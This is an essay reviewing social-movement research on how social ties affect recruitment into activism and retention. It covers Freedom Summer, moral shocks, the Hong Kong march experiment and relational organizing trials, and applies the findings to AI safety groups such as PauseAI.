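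People stay home for a different reason at each step, so organizers need to respond differently. They need to offer arguments to people who disagree with the movement and leaflets to those who never heard about the march. A supporter who heard about it but sees no point in going may need a friend who is going, while one with a sick child may only need a different date.

Losses at each step compound. Suppose half the people at each step go on to the next. Out of every 1,000 residents of a town, 500 would sympathize, 250 of those would hear about the march, 125 would want to go, and about 62 would turn up, so a movement that half the town supports could still have a small march. Turnout would double to 125 if the organizers reached every sympathizer, or if they helped everyone who wanted to go get there. Which option takes less effort depends on where the losses actually are.

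According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison reading list, network ties were the strongest predictor both of hearing about the Dutch march and of deciding to go. Friends pass on information, which a newspaper or an advertisement can also do. They also make taking part more attractive, perhaps because a march is more enjoyable with company or because it is hard to let a friend go alone. Florence Passy (2001), who studied members of a Swiss campaign group for development, identified a third, earlier role in which networks shape people's identities and make them receptive to the cause before anyone invites them to take part.

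PauseAI thinks that concern about AI is already widespread but almost entirely unorganized. If so, its groups have much less to gain from the first step than from the other three. It also says that newcomers to the federation are arriving faster than it can take them in, although some chapters have room for more. In that situation, asking more friends to sign up would leave more people waiting. Friends would be more useful for getting people who have already signed up to come to a meeting.

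People who sign up can also lose interest while they wait. In 1994 Oegema and Klandermans published a second study, of a Dutch petition campaign against nuclear weapons. They separated supporters who lost their willingness to sign from those who stayed willing but never signed. According to the reading list, the best-connected people were the least likely to drop away. If ties make a difference even for signing a petition, they may matter for low-risk activities as well as for risky ones like Freedom Summer. But well-connected people may also have been more committed to begin with, or easier for organizers to reach.

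### People who join before they agree

Ziad Munson's *The Making of Pro-life Activists* (2008) suggests that people can take part in a movement before they sympathize with it, whereas Klandermans and Oegema put sympathy first. Munson interviewed people in the American anti-abortion movement and found that many had taken part before they held firm views on abortion. Some had considered themselves pro-choice. They typically encountered the movement through someone they knew when their lives were changing, such as after moving to a new city or starting college. They went to an event, got to know the people there, and worked out what they believed as they became more involved.

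On this account, personal contact can bring in people who already agree, but it can also produce the belief that seems to explain why someone joined. An organizer who approached only convinced opponents of abortion would have missed many of the activists Munson studied.

Interviews about the past have limits. Someone who has changed her mind may exaggerate how undecided she used to be because it makes a better story. It is also hard to know how many people went to one event with a friend, remained unconvinced and never came back. If there were hundreds of them for every person who became an activist, inviting undecided people would be an inefficient way to recruit.

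Munson's route is plausible for AI groups because many people have no settled opinion about the dangers of advanced AI. A newcomer to a city might go to a discussion evening or a picnic to meet people, and only later decide whether she supports a moratorium. A chapter that required people to accept its position before attending anything would lose her, while a social meetup would bring her to at least one event.

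### Moral shocks and strangers

James Jasper and Jane Poulsen made the best-known case against relying too heavily on networks in *Recruiting Strangers and Friends* (1995). They surveyed animal rights and anti-nuclear protesters about what had led them to take part. Fewer of the animal rights protesters said that family, friends or earlier activism in other causes had been important. Animal rights groups also attracted more people with no ties to existing activist networks than the anti-nuclear movement did.

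Jasper and Poulsen thought moral shocks had brought these strangers in. They thought the most effective shocks came through condensing symbols, images or phrases that convey a whole argument at once. Someone who sees a photograph of a cat with electrodes in its skull can understand what is happening, who is suffering and who is responsible without a friend to explain it. Jasper and Poulsen thought researchers had become so interested in networks that they neglected messages broadcast to strangers.

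Their study has the same weakness as Snow's, since it surveyed only people who were already protesting. Almost everyone who sees a shocking photograph does nothing about it, and those people don't appear in the survey. Protesters may also prefer to credit their own conscience rather than a friend's influence. The comparison between the two movements is still informative, as long as these distortions affected both about equally.

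Later writers on animal rights disagree about moral shocks. In *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy*, a review of the research, Wrenn (2013) discusses an argument that one wing of the movement fails to recruit because it makes too little use of descriptions of suffering. Wrenn, more cautiously, thinks such descriptions can sometimes help, but that their effect depends on people's existing beliefs and identity. Even in this movement, friends seem to matter for some decisions. In *A Month of Vegan Research*, Wrenn cites research finding that most people become vegan because they know other vegans, and suggests moral shocks as a possible route for people who don't know any.

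Jasper and Poulsen's findings may differ from McAdam's partly because the movements asked different things of people. A legal demonstration outside a laboratory takes an afternoon, and someone who knows nobody there can leave if she doesn't like it. Going to Mississippi in 1964 was a longer and more dangerous commitment, and few people would have made it just because they saw a photograph.

### Which pattern do AI groups fit?

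The surge in PauseAI's sign-ups after the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation looks much more like the animal rights movement that Jasper and Poulsen studied than like Freedom Summer. Friends ask each other to join things all year, and it is hard to see why they would have become several times more persuasive in one week of September. News such as Coxon's warning can reach millions of people at once. Such news may also work as a condensing symbol, since people can understand why an insider's resignation is alarming without knowing how an AI model works.

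Still, the timing doesn't rule out a role for social ties, because alarming news also gives members a reason to contact their friends. PauseAI says it has thousands of supporters and volunteers. If it has 6,000 and one in ten persuaded a friend to join, that would have added 600 people, enough to explain the whole rise from about 100 sign-ups a week to 681. That many successful requests in a week seems unlikely, but some of the 681 surely heard the news from a friend or decided to apply after talking to one.

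PauseAI's strategy already allows for people to join either through trusted relationships or during a sudden surge of participation far beyond a movement's usual base. It borrows the second idea from the activists Mark and Paul Engler, who call such a surge a "moment of the whirlwind." PauseAI expects these moments to be brief and wants local groups in place beforehand to take advantage of them. The Englers' idea fits the events of 2026 better than PauseAI's claim that recruitment mostly follows existing ties.

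The pattern probably varies between organizations. Pull the Plug drew some of its members from Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, much as the anti-nuclear movement drew on earlier activism. Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI. In Germany, PauseAI finds people to lead new local groups among its existing volunteers or through effective altruism and AI safety communities. These existing networks seem to have supplied founders and organizers in particular. Strangers who join after a news story may be more common among ordinary sign-ups. That would fit the idea that social ties matter more as the commitment grows, but a few examples can't establish it.

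None of the AI groups appears to have published a survey of how its members first heard of it. To be useful here, such a survey would also need a question about what got members to their first meeting, because someone can hear about PauseAI on the news and then go only because a friend offers to come too. Her answer about how she first heard of the group would not show the friend's role.

It would also be best to collect the answers before the next shock. When the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, researchers were already studying the area's anti-nuclear movement. Sherry Cable and her colleagues (1988) could therefore examine how activists' networks before the accident affected what they did afterwards. If PauseAI ran a survey now, it would have to rely on what its September recruits remember about a frightening week.

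PauseAI could run a study like McAdam's by adding a question to its volunteer application form: "Do you know anyone who already takes part, and did they ask you to apply?" It could then record who came to a meeting within three months, and compare applicants who had friends in the group with those who had none. This would cost almost nothing, and PauseAI wouldn't need to wait long for a large enough sample, because one more week like Coxon's would supply a sample about 70 percent as large as McAdam's.

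## Do social ties keep people active once they have joined?

PauseAI couldn't tell which of its September recruits would still be active a year later, even if it knew who had persuaded each of them to apply. People join with a single decision, often in an unusual week, but to stay active they have to keep deciding to attend, even when there is little news and the meeting is across town. Most of the people in McKenna's American study came only once.

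The ties that bring people into a group may differ from the ones that keep them there. A woman's flatmate may bring her to a first meeting, then get a new job and stop coming. If the woman keeps going, it may be because of people she has met there. Evidence that friends recruit each other therefore can't show that strangers who become friends keep each other involved. Someone who had no friends in the movement and applied after reading about Jacob Coxon might still stay because of the friends she makes in it. So an AI group could recruit mostly strangers and still depend heavily on social ties to keep them.

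The selection effect also makes it hard to study why people stay. If the same thirty people attend two marches a year apart, the first march may have made them want to go to the second, or they may be people who would have gone to both anyway.

### The Hong Kong experiment

Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, separated these explanations by changing who went to the first march. Every year on 1 July, the anniversary of Hong Kong's return from Britain to China, people marched through the city to demand political rights from the Chinese Communist Party. The 2017 and 2018 marches were legal and peaceful, and each drew about 50,000 people. In June 2017 the researchers surveyed about 1,100 undergraduates at a Hong Kong university and picked some at random to earn HK$350 (about US$45) for spending five minutes at the march gathering information on crowd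 size. They paid for information rather than attendance because they thought paying people to attend might attract students quite unlike ordinary protesters.

To check whether the money itself made students more likely to protest, the researchers offered some of the other students similar money to report on crowding in metro stations a weekend later. The money apparently didn't have that effect, since the metro group marched at about the same rate as students who got no offer.

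The researchers also varied how many of a student's peers got the offer to report on the march. They sorted the students into 98 small circles, mostly of people in the same year and subject, and randomly chose whether none, about 1 percent, half or three quarters of each circle would get the offer. In the 1 percent circles, at most one student got it. In July 2018, after a march for which nobody got an offer, they asked the students whether they had gone. In all, 849 students completed every survey.

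The offer raised attendance in 2017 by 10.6 percentage points, from 1.2 percent among students who didn't receive it. A year later, the students who had received it were still 5.0 points more likely to march than the others, of whom 2.5 percent marched. The offer had changed what only about one student in ten did in 2017, so those students probably account for the later difference. Dividing 5.0 by 10.6 gives 0.47, so going in 2017 made them about 47 percentage points more likely to go in 2018. Because the offer was assigned at random, this can't be a selection effect, which shows that taking part once can cause people to take part again.

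The later effect depended on how many others in the circle had received the offer. The table shows the offer's effect on a student, in percentage points.

| Share of the circle that got the offer | Marched in 2017 | Marched in 2018 | Made new or stronger friendships with politically active people |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 percent | +13.3 | −3.3 | −3.6 |
| 50 percent | +10.5 | +2.9 | +3.7 |
| 75 percent | +10.5 | +8.4 | +2.2 |

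In 2017, the offer's effect did not clearly depend on how many others in a student's circle had also received it. By 2018, the offer had no lasting effect on students who had been the only ones in their circle to receive it, and its effect was largest where three quarters of the circle had. Noam Yuchtman, one of the researchers, told the American Economic Association that the way to produce people who stay committed for the long run is "through social groups."

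But the evidence about company rests on very few people. About 38 of the 849 students marched in 2018. In about 20 circles, at most one student got the offer, so no more than about 20 students got it alone. Judging by the table, two or three of them marched in 2017 because of the offer, and perhaps one would have returned if the average pattern had held. The researchers acknowledge that the negative figure for this group may be due to chance. Many more students were in circles where half or three quarters got the offer, but a gap as large as the one between those two kinds of circle would appear about one time in ten even if company made no difference.

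The percentages also refer only to students who took the survey, usually 10 to 20 percent of undergraduates. So even in a 75 percent circle, perhaps one classmate in ten got the offer, and only about one in eight of those marched. It is a little surprising that so few fellow marchers would affect anyone's behaviour a year later.

This is still the best causal evidence on the question, and it gives a chapter some reason to invite several people from the same office or course to the same event, at no extra cost. But the study measured only whether students reported going to one more march a year later, while an AI safety group needs volunteers who come back in two weeks.

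### Friends inside the group and outside it

McPherson, Popielarz and Drobnič (1992), in *Social Networks and Organizational Dynamics*, studied membership over longer stretches of people's lives by interviewing them about when they had joined and left voluntary groups and about the people they knew. They expected ties to fellow members to lengthen membership and ties to outsiders to shorten it. Consistent with the second expectation, people with more weak ties, and more ties to people socially unlike themselves, were more likely to leave their current groups and join new ones.

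Friends outside a group compete with it for a member's evenings and may invite the member to groups of their own. A member whose friends are all in the group gets fewer such invitations and would miss those friends if he left.

Weak ties can help a group recruit while making it harder to keep members. Simonson, Block and colleagues (2024) credit weak ties with helping the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests grow into a national mobilization. But acquaintances can also tell members about other movements, which may draw them away. In *Evolution on a Dancing Landscape*, McPherson and Ranger-Moore model social networks as affecting both how groups gain members and how they lose them.

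Suppose a chapter made up mostly of computer science students recruits a retired nurse. She probably has few friends among the students and many elsewhere, so this research suggests that she would leave sooner than they would, even if she is just as worried about AI. If recruits like her keep leaving early, the chapter will still be mostly computer science students, however widely it recruits.

These findings are correlations, however. Someone who is losing interest in a group may start spending more time with people outside it, so the outside friendships could be a result of losing interest rather than a cause. People may also misremember when they joined and left. And the researchers studied voluntary groups in general, but members of a political campaign may behave differently from members of a choir.

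### Freedom Summer's volunteers in later life

McAdam's *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989) challenges the popular belief that 1960s activists sold out and became yuppies. It follows up on the Freedom Summer applicants about twenty years later and, like his recruitment study, compares people who went to Mississippi with people who had applied but stayed home.

McAdam concluded that the summer "effectively resocialized and radicalized" the volunteers, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, and laid the groundwork for a nationwide network of activists. Two decades later, most were still on the left. In a passage quoted in Milan's *Personal costs of activism*, he calls them "idealists in a cynical age" and describes a growing distance between them and the rest of society.

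If the network helped keep volunteers active, it did so after the project had ended. A volunteer who registered voters in 1964 and protested against the Vietnam War in 1968 was still an activist after leaving the first campaign, but an organization that looked only at its own records would count her as a loss.

The comparison with the no-shows is useful, but it can't establish what caused the difference because the two groups already differed before the summer began. The volunteers might have stayed more active even if the project had been cancelled. The Hong Kong experiment makes it more plausible that participation itself had an effect, though a summer in Mississippi was a very different experience from an afternoon march.

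In *The Civic Impact of Youth Volunteerism*, a lecture for Stanford Social Innovation Review, McAdam argues, however, that the great majority of volunteer experiences have little effect on later civic life. He also followed up people accepted by Teach for America, which places graduates in schools in poor areas. Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach for America* reports that he called the difference between the two programmes a "curious contrast".

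One possible reason for the contrast is that the Mississippi volunteers came home to a growing movement that had more for them to do. If so, an intense weekend such as PauseCon may have little lasting effect on someone with no active group in her city.

### Communities for people who expected prison

The Plowshares movement deliberately built communities to keep activists going. *Strategic Changes and Cultural Adaptations* (Nepstad and Vinthagen, 2008) describes the movement's first action, in 1980. Eight people entered a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania, hammered on parts of nuclear missiles, poured blood on documents and knelt to pray. Courts sentenced them to five to ten years in prison.

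Two of the movement's founders, the Catholic priests Daniel and Philip Berrigan, had already gone to prison for destroying draft records during the Vietnam War. They believed people needed strong support to live that way. Before the first Plowshares action, they formed Jonah House, whose residents share their money and live in voluntary poverty. They also organized retreats that grew into a wider network, the Atlantic Life Community. Americans have since carried out roughly 50 Plowshares actions. The movement survived the early 1990s, when the Cold War was ending and a third of peace organizations disbanded.

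The Berrigans built these communities before the Plowshares actions, so the ties can't simply have resulted from long service in the movement. But the members had other reasons to stay. They shared an intense religious commitment, and the political scientist David Meyer, in an endorsement of Nepstad's *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement*, credits a kind of faith with keeping them going. They had also made large sacrifices. Nepstad and Vinthagen cite earlier scholars who argued that movements last longer when members have to give up a lot, because failure would make those sacrifices seem pointless. A sacrifice such as five years in prison may therefore keep people in a movement even if they have no friends there.

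Activists also tried to start Plowshares movements in Sweden and Britain, and in both countries they changed the American symbolism, strategy and organization. The Swedish movement eventually collapsed, while part of the British one kept going. The countries differed in too many other ways to conclude that weaker ties among the Swedes explain this. For example, only 4 percent of Swedes attended church, and Britain, unlike Sweden, had nuclear weapons to protest against.

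Research on committed activists often lacks a good comparison with people who quit. Nepstad's book relies mainly on 54 surveys and 35 interviews, according to Times Higher Education's *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement*. *Persistent Pacifism* (Wehr and Downton, 1998) bases its theory of sustained commitment on interviews with thirty peace activists, all of whom had persisted. Interviews with people who stayed can't show whether those who left had fewer friends in the movement.

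### How could ties keep people active?

The simplest possibility is that people come back because they enjoy the company. The Hong Kong researchers thought that friendships formed at the 2017 march, or soon afterwards, helped explain their result. They had good reason to doubt that existing friendships were responsible. In the 75 percent circles, attendance didn't rise among students who didn't get the offer, even though they had as many existing friends among those who did. If those friends had been encouraging them to march, their attendance should have risen too.

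Their direct evidence of new friendships is weaker. The offer increased new political friendships by 3.7 points in the 50 percent circles but only 2.2 points in the 75 percent circles, where its effect on marching was much larger. The researchers also didn't ask about these friendships until after the 2018 march, so some may have formed there. And because they randomized the offers, not the friendships, they couldn't prove that friendship caused people to march even if the two effects had matched.

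Friends can also provide practical help, such as telling someone where to meet for a protest and how to get there, or sharing a taxi home. Among students who had received the offer in 2017 and planned to march in 2018, more than 40 percent of those in the 75 percent circles did march, the highest rate of any group. This fits the idea that friends help each other act on their plans, although only about 77 students in the whole study had planned to go. Jonah House residents went much further by pooling their money, which presumably let them risk prison with less worry about the rent.

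The same 40 percent could reflect obligation, because it is harder to stay home after telling a friend that you will be there. Han's Obama campaign volunteer, who couldn't let her team down, is a clear example. *Mobilizing in Black Boxes* (Kitts, 2000) discusses a broader version, in which people participate in exchange for rewards such as their friends' approval. Most of the evidence for obligation comes from activists' own accounts. A chapter could test obligation separately from practical help by sending every newcomer full travel details and having a randomly chosen half promise a particular member that they will come.

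Shared identity could last longer than either, because a person who thinks of herself as an activist may keep acting like one after her friends move away. The later lives of the Freedom Summer volunteers fit this account. In Hong Kong, the researchers found no compelling evidence that a change in political preferences explained who kept marching. But their estimates were noisy, and a person's identity can change while her opinions stay the same. A student who had always supported democracy, for example, could start to see herself as a protester.

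People may also stay because their friends convince them that joint action can work. In *Social Networks and Individual Perceptions*, Passy and Giugni (2001) surveyed members of a major organization in the Swiss solidarity movement and found that both social networks and members' own perceptions helped explain differences in participation. But they compared members with each other, not with people who had left. Members who do a lot may also come to believe in joint action because they have put so much work into it.

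The Hong Kong findings complicate this explanation. Students who got the offer along with many others in their circle became more optimistic about other people's support for the movement, while those who got it alone became more pessimistic. But such optimism may not increase turnout. In an earlier experiment with students at the same university, the researchers found that students were less likely to protest when they expected a bigger crowd, perhaps because their own presence seemed less necessary.

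The researchers suggest that friends and strangers may have opposite effects on turnout. A large crowd of strangers can make one more person seem unnecessary, while a friend's attendance makes the day more enjoyable and easier to arrange. If so, telling a volunteer that two people she likes are coming could raise turnout more than telling her that thousands are expected. This has little bearing on a chapter meeting of eight, where everyone can see that one absence matters.

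### How ties pull people out

Some ties lead members to do less or quit, just as some discourage people from joining. Kitts uses the term multivalence to mean that ties can inhibit participation as well as promote it. A tie's effect depends partly on how much a person values the relationship and partly on whether the other person encourages or discourages participation. For example, an irritating member who keeps urging a volunteer to do more may drive him away.

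Friends may also leave together. Kitts cites a 1986 study of employee turnover by David Krackhardt and Lyman Porter, who called this a snowball effect. Such departures could be a serious problem for a local group even if friendship did not change the average member's chance of leaving.

If a chapter has twelve regulars and each has a one in four chance of leaving during the year, it will lose three on average. If they decide independently, the chance of losing six or more is only about 5 percent. If the chapter instead consists of two sets of six friends, and each set stays or leaves as a whole, the average loss is still three, but the chance of losing six or more rises to about 44 percent. Inviting friends to join together, as the Hong Kong study encourages, could therefore make a chapter more vulnerable to a sudden collapse unless those friends also befriend other members.

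Family ties can lead people to leave a group even when their relatives support the cause. A volunteer with a new baby or a sick parent may leave because she has less time, not because she has changed her mind. Affection alone would probably not have kept Han's Obama volunteer involved during her husband's illness if her team had insisted on meeting across town. A supportive group can sometimes adapt to a member's circumstances, but a volunteer with a newborn may still need to stop for a year.

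Another reason people leave is burnout, when the stress of activism builds up until they can no longer continue. Friends can help by sharing the work and noticing when someone is exhausted, but they can also cause the stress. Paul Gorski interviewed American racial justice activists for a study published in 2019 and identified conflict and mistreatment within movements as one cause of burnout, alongside hostility from outside.

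Obligation may make burnout worse. A volunteer who can't bear to disappoint her team might keep going for six months after she should have taken a break, then quit for good. If her chapter measured retention at six months, her sense of duty would seem to have helped. AI safety groups may be especially prone to this because some members believe humanity has only a few years left, which probably makes it hard to take time off.

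### Leaving and coming back

People who take a break from activism may return to it. In *Patterns of Protest* (2012), the sociologist Catherine Corrigall-Brown distinguishes people who persist in a movement from those who transfer to another cause, those who stop for a time and later return, and those who leave for good. Counting active volunteers on a single date doesn't show which of the last three groups an absent person belongs to. If a student misses every meeting during her exams and comes back in July, a chapter that counts its volunteers in June will record her as lost.

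The Hong Kong study has a similar limit because it measured attendance at only two marches. A student who skipped the 2018 march could have returned the next year.

Ties might matter most for people who stop and later return. A former volunteer who still has dinner with two members will hear about the next campaign, and one of them can ask her to help. Someone who knew nobody well may never hear from the group again. But a person who left after a painful argument with friends may find it harder to return than someone who drifted away. A chapter could investigate this by asking everyone who was active a year earlier, including those who have stopped coming, what they are doing now and whether they still see anyone from the group. Some who left might be working on AI safety elsewhere.

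## What have experiments shown about asking people through relationships?

An organizer can decide who contacts a newcomer, what they say and how often they call, though she can't make two volunteers become friends. Researchers can randomize those decisions to test at least part of the claim that a group can deliberately create the effect of social ties. Most of their experiments measure a single action, usually within weeks of the request.

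### Han's experiments with a health reform group

*The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (Han, 2016) reports three field experiments on what Han calls a relational context. She told Good Authority that organizations can encourage activism by making people feel that they are likely to develop the relationships they want there, both with each other and with the organization. Han worked with an organization campaigning for healthcare reform in the United States. Many of its members were probably doctors or nurses, since one of its emails mentioned "our patients".

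According to Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, Han randomly divided the organization's 3,750 members into three groups and emailed everyone a request to sign a pledge supporting reform. One group got a standard appeal, and 3.7 percent signed. Another got the same appeal with a paragraph thanking them for sharing their views in the past, and 8.9 percent signed. For the last group, Han added each member's own words from an earlier survey, and 11.0 percent signed.

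If the groups were equal in size, those rates mean about 46, 111 and 138 signatures. The gap between the standard appeal and the other two is too large to plausibly be chance. The difference between 111 and 138 is less certain, so an organizer who doesn't have time to look up what each member once wrote might lose little by sending a general acknowledgement.

In another experiment, the organization emailed new members and asked each to recruit three other people with a petition. Recipients whose emails mentioned that they had recently joined were three times as likely to recruit others, according to Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on How Relationships Improve Mobilisation*. The ratio alone doesn't show how many people they recruited, and that number could still be small.

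Han's remaining experiment is the most relevant to a local group because it measured attendance at a meeting. Callers phoned people who had come to a past event and invited them to another. In some calls, they also asked how the person had found the last event, what it had accomplished for them and how the organization could improve. Magee reports that 1.4 percent of people came after the standard call and 11.0 percent after the longer one. Commons Library instead gives 12.5 and 42 percent.

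The longer call did better in both pairs of figures, but the two pairs can't describe the same set of people. Magee may have counted everyone on the call lists, while Commons Library may have counted only people who answered the phone or said they would come. If so, Magee's figures are safer to plan with. They are also a fairer test, because the conversation may have changed who said yes, in which case the people who said yes after each kind of call aren't comparable.

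None of this required anyone to form a relationship. In the email experiments, the organization added a sentence or a paragraph to its emails. The organizer who wrote the Commons Library summary found the research "a bit smutty", because groups could use these methods as tricks to get a better response without building relationships. Han describes organizations that "emulate" features of social relationships. Her results are good evidence that people respond when an organization seems to know them, but can't show what a real friendship would add.

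The phone experiment came closer to a real relationship because the callers listened. But the longer call also took more of the person's time and reminded them of an evening they may have enjoyed. Either could have raised attendance even if people felt no closer to the caller.

An earlier experiment by Han, published in 2009, suggests that a feeling of connection can form quickly. Magee describes how four research assistants stopped 166 pedestrians and asked them to support an environmental group. Some appeals included a scripted memory of swimming and canoeing in a lake in the assistant's home state. People who heard about the lake were more likely to donate (68 percent, compared with 49 percent of the others) and more likely to call the assistant likeable. This is encouraging for an organizer who knows nobody in a new city, but it also means that people may respond to a personal appeal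 without any tie to the person making it.

### Texts between friends

Voter turnout trials come closer to testing the effect of existing ties, because the sender of each message already knows the recipient. *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* (Schein, Vafa and colleagues, 2021) analyses an experiment run before the 2018 US midterm elections by Outvote, a phone app for reminding friends to vote. Users synced their contacts with the app and chose whom to text. The app then opened a message to each person in turn, and users could send the default text or write their own.

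The Outvote app let users choose which friends to text, then randomly skipped about one in twenty of the people they had chosen. Because users had wanted to text both the skipped and unskipped friends, Schein and colleagues could compare the two groups' turnout in public voting records. They point out that if the app had instead told users to text a random half of their contacts, people would have had to text bosses and ex-boyfriends, and those messages might have felt like spam.

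In one experiment, a text from a friend raised turnout by an estimated 8.3 percentage points, among the largest effects in research on getting people to vote. Mass texts and emails typically add less than one point. The estimate is imprecise, though, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.2 to 15.3 points, so the true effect could be only slightly larger than that of a mass email, or much larger.

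About 98 percent of the texts were the default message or a minor variation, such as one with an emoji. The Outvote trial therefore tested impersonal messages from friends, while Han tested personal emails from an organization. Both seem to have worked, but neither trial can show how much more a friend would achieve with a personal message.

### Being assigned to contact and being contacted

The 8.3 points are an estimate of the effect of getting a text. The effect of being on a list of people to text is usually much smaller because volunteers don't reach everyone on their lists.

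Suppose a campaign randomly splits 2,000 friends of its volunteers into two groups of 1,000 and asks the volunteers to text only the first group. They text 250 people in the first group and none in the second. In the first group, 520 people then vote, compared with 500 in the second.

The effect of being assigned to contact is 2 percentage points, because 52 percent voted instead of 50. But only 250 people got a text, and the texts must have produced all 20 additional votes. The effect of being contacted is therefore 20 divided by 250, or 8 percentage points. The Hong Kong study used the same kind of calculation to estimate how much attending one march affected attendance at the next.

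A campaign predicting how many votes its programme will produce needs the 2-point figure, since it can't make every volunteer send every text, while the 8-point figure is the relevant one for a volunteer deciding whether to text a friend. If the campaign takes 8 points as the effect of the whole programme, it will expect 80 more votes from its 1,000 names and get 20.

Comparing the 250 people who got a text with everyone else would be the wrong way to get the 8 points, because volunteers probably text their closest friends first, or the people they expect to agree, and those people may have been more likely to vote anyway. Dividing the difference in turnout between the two random halves avoids this problem, as long as being on the list affects turnout only through the text.

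In Outvote's data, though, only 29 percent of the eligible friends whom the app didn't skip got a text, because users often made long lists and stopped partway through. Users also texted 13 percent of the skipped friends, usually by adding them to a new list. So the app's skipping changed whether a text arrived for only about 16 in every 100 eligible friends. To get a more precise estimate, the researchers narrowed the sample to people nearer the top of the lists, whom users were more likely to reach, and to people whose voting records they could match reliably. The 8.3 points come from this narrower sample.

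The estimate also covers only friends whom users texted if the app didn't skip them and didn't text if it did. It leaves out anyone a user would have texted even if the app skipped them, who may well have been a closest friend or a partner. The trial therefore can't show how people respond to texts from those they are closest to.

### Captains and their lists

Turnout Nation's pilot, which Green and McClellan ran with 43 captains in 2019, asked much more of its volunteers than Outvote did. The captains often contacted people several times and spoke to them live. According to Blue State's *Truly remarkable look at relational organizing*, the programme raised turnout by 13.2 points across the four states. (Blue State writes "percent", but the figure is in percentage points.)

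*List Based Relational Organizing and Polling Place Vote Tripling*, a report on a later trial in an Ohio primary, calls this the largest effect of assigning voters to be contacted in any public turnout experiment in two decades. If the captains failed to reach some people on their lists, the effect on those they did reach was larger.

Repeated contact from a captain may work better than one default text. But Turnout Nation had few captains, and people who agree to spend weeks urging their relatives to vote in a local election are surely unusual. Another campaign might struggle to find a thousand like them. The report on the Ohio primary describes scale as the persistent challenge for programmes like these, and its researchers expected similar efforts elsewhere to have smaller effects. But they calculated that even if the true effect were a quarter of their estimate, each additional vote would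 cost $26, which would make the programme one of the most cost-effective in recent years.

In Ohio, Turnout Nation gave its captains a staff organizer, who offered extra instruction and regular check-ins. Turnout there rose by 17.1 points. The researchers randomized voters within each captain's list but did not randomize which captains received coaching, so we can't tell how much the coaching contributed. Ohio's captains may have been more energetic than captains elsewhere, or may have known more people who needed encouragement to vote.

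### When supporters don't ask their friends

Supporters who agree to contact their friends may not do so, so a relational programme can fail even when friends are persuasive. Users of Outvote, an app for texting friends, had chosen to download it and had picked the friends themselves. Around 5,000 of them listed 500,000 people but sent about 132,000 texts, roughly one for every four people listed.

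Vote Rev, an American group that develops ways to raise turnout, reports a later trial in *High-traffic pledge collection* (2024). Before the 2022 midterms, it sent canvassers to college campuses and other busy places in four states to ask passers-by to pledge to remind up to five friends to vote, and 30,838 people agreed. Weeks later, Vote Rev texted a random half of the pledgers to remind them of the promise. Some of them also got a handwritten letter.

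The reminders did not clearly raise turnout among recipients' friends. It was about 0.3 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be chance in a final sample of 67,880 friends. Academics who independently analysed the data reached the same conclusion. Vote Rev's account is more credible because it published this disappointing result even though it wanted the tactic to work.

Turnout among the pledgers who got only text reminders was 1.3 points lower than among those who got no reminder. Vote Rev doubts that the texts caused this, partly because there was a similar gap between the two groups in 2018, four years before the trial.

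Everyone in the trial had pledged, so Vote Rev could measure only the effect of the later reminder, and some people who got no reminder may have kept their promise anyway. The trial therefore doesn't show that friends have no influence. Vote Rev suspects that a short conversation with a canvasser didn't motivate people enough to follow through. It surveyed the pledgers after the election to check, but fewer than 1 percent responded.

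Outvote's result makes this explanation plausible. If contact from a friend raises turnout by 8 points, a difference of 0.3 points would mean that the reminders led pledgers to contact only about 4 in every 100 of their friends. Almost all the potential benefit would have been lost because pledgers didn't send the texts they had promised.

Asking people to contact friends immediately may help. During a Georgia runoff election, Vote Rev's canvassers asked passers-by to message their friends on the spot, and turnout among those friends rose.

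An AI safety group could apply this at the end of a teach-in by giving everyone two minutes to invite one friend to the next event. If the organizer asks them to do it at home instead, many will probably forget.

### Complex contagion

One request may not be enough, even from a friend, because people adopt some behaviours only after several of their contacts have. This pattern is called complex contagion. For example, someone who would feel foolish as the only person from her office at a protest might go if three colleagues were going. News usually spreads more simply, since a person needs to hear it only once.

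The difference affects which networks work best. Suppose people join only after two friends have joined, and Anna and Ben have both just joined. If they have a friend in common, Carla, she now knows two members and joins too. Other people who know both Ben and Carla may follow. If Anna and Ben have separate friends, each of those friends knows just one member, and nobody else joins. News would spread better through separate friends, because Anna and Ben would not waste time telling the same people.

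In 2010 the sociologist Damon Centola published an experiment that tested this with 1,528 people in an online health community. He gave each person several anonymous "health buddies" and randomly placed them in one of two kinds of network. In the clustered networks, a person's buddies tended to be each other's buddies too, while in the random networks, people had just as many buddies but those buddies were rarely connected to each other. When someone registered for a health forum, their buddies got an email about it.

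About 54 percent of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38 percent in the random ones, and registration spread about four times as fast. Centola assigned the buddies at random, so similarity between friends can't explain the result. People who heard from several buddies were also more likely to return to the forum after registering, though they may have differed in other ways from people who heard from only one.

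In the experiment, additional emails made people more likely to register, but not everyone needed more than one. Registration in each network started with a single person, so somebody must have followed after just one email.

PauseAI uses complex contagion to explain why it invests in volunteers who train other volunteers instead of relying on publicity. It argues that people need repeated contact through overlapping, trusted ties before they take a public stance that is controversial or requires sacrifice, and that mass exposure alone won't persuade them. It thinks its volunteers can provide this contact by bringing the case for a pause into their own networks.

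Centola's experiment supports the claim about overlapping ties much better than the claim about trust. The buddies were anonymous strangers, so participants had no particular reason to trust them. Registering for a free health forum was also easy and uncontroversial. A controversial step would plausibly need more reinforcement than an easy one, but the experiment didn't compare the two.

PauseAI's argument also has an awkward implication for its recruiting. A volunteer who is the only member in her circle gives her friends only one contact in the movement, however much they trust her. If the theory is right, three volunteers in the same office may win over more colleagues than three in different cities. The Hong Kong march experiment weakly supports this idea.

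### From voting to volunteering

Voting is brief and familiar, and most people approve of it, so a friend who sends a reminder doesn't need to explain what an election is or why anyone would vote. Volunteering on AI risk takes many evenings, few people have done it before, and some of a volunteer's friends will think the idea is strange.

A text can work as a reminder only if the person already half intends to act. In Vote Rev's trial, about 35 percent of the friends voted in 2022 and 57 percent had voted in 2020, so many of them evidently vote in some elections and skip others. A reminder can affect whether they vote. Hardly anyone already half intends to attend an AI safety meeting.

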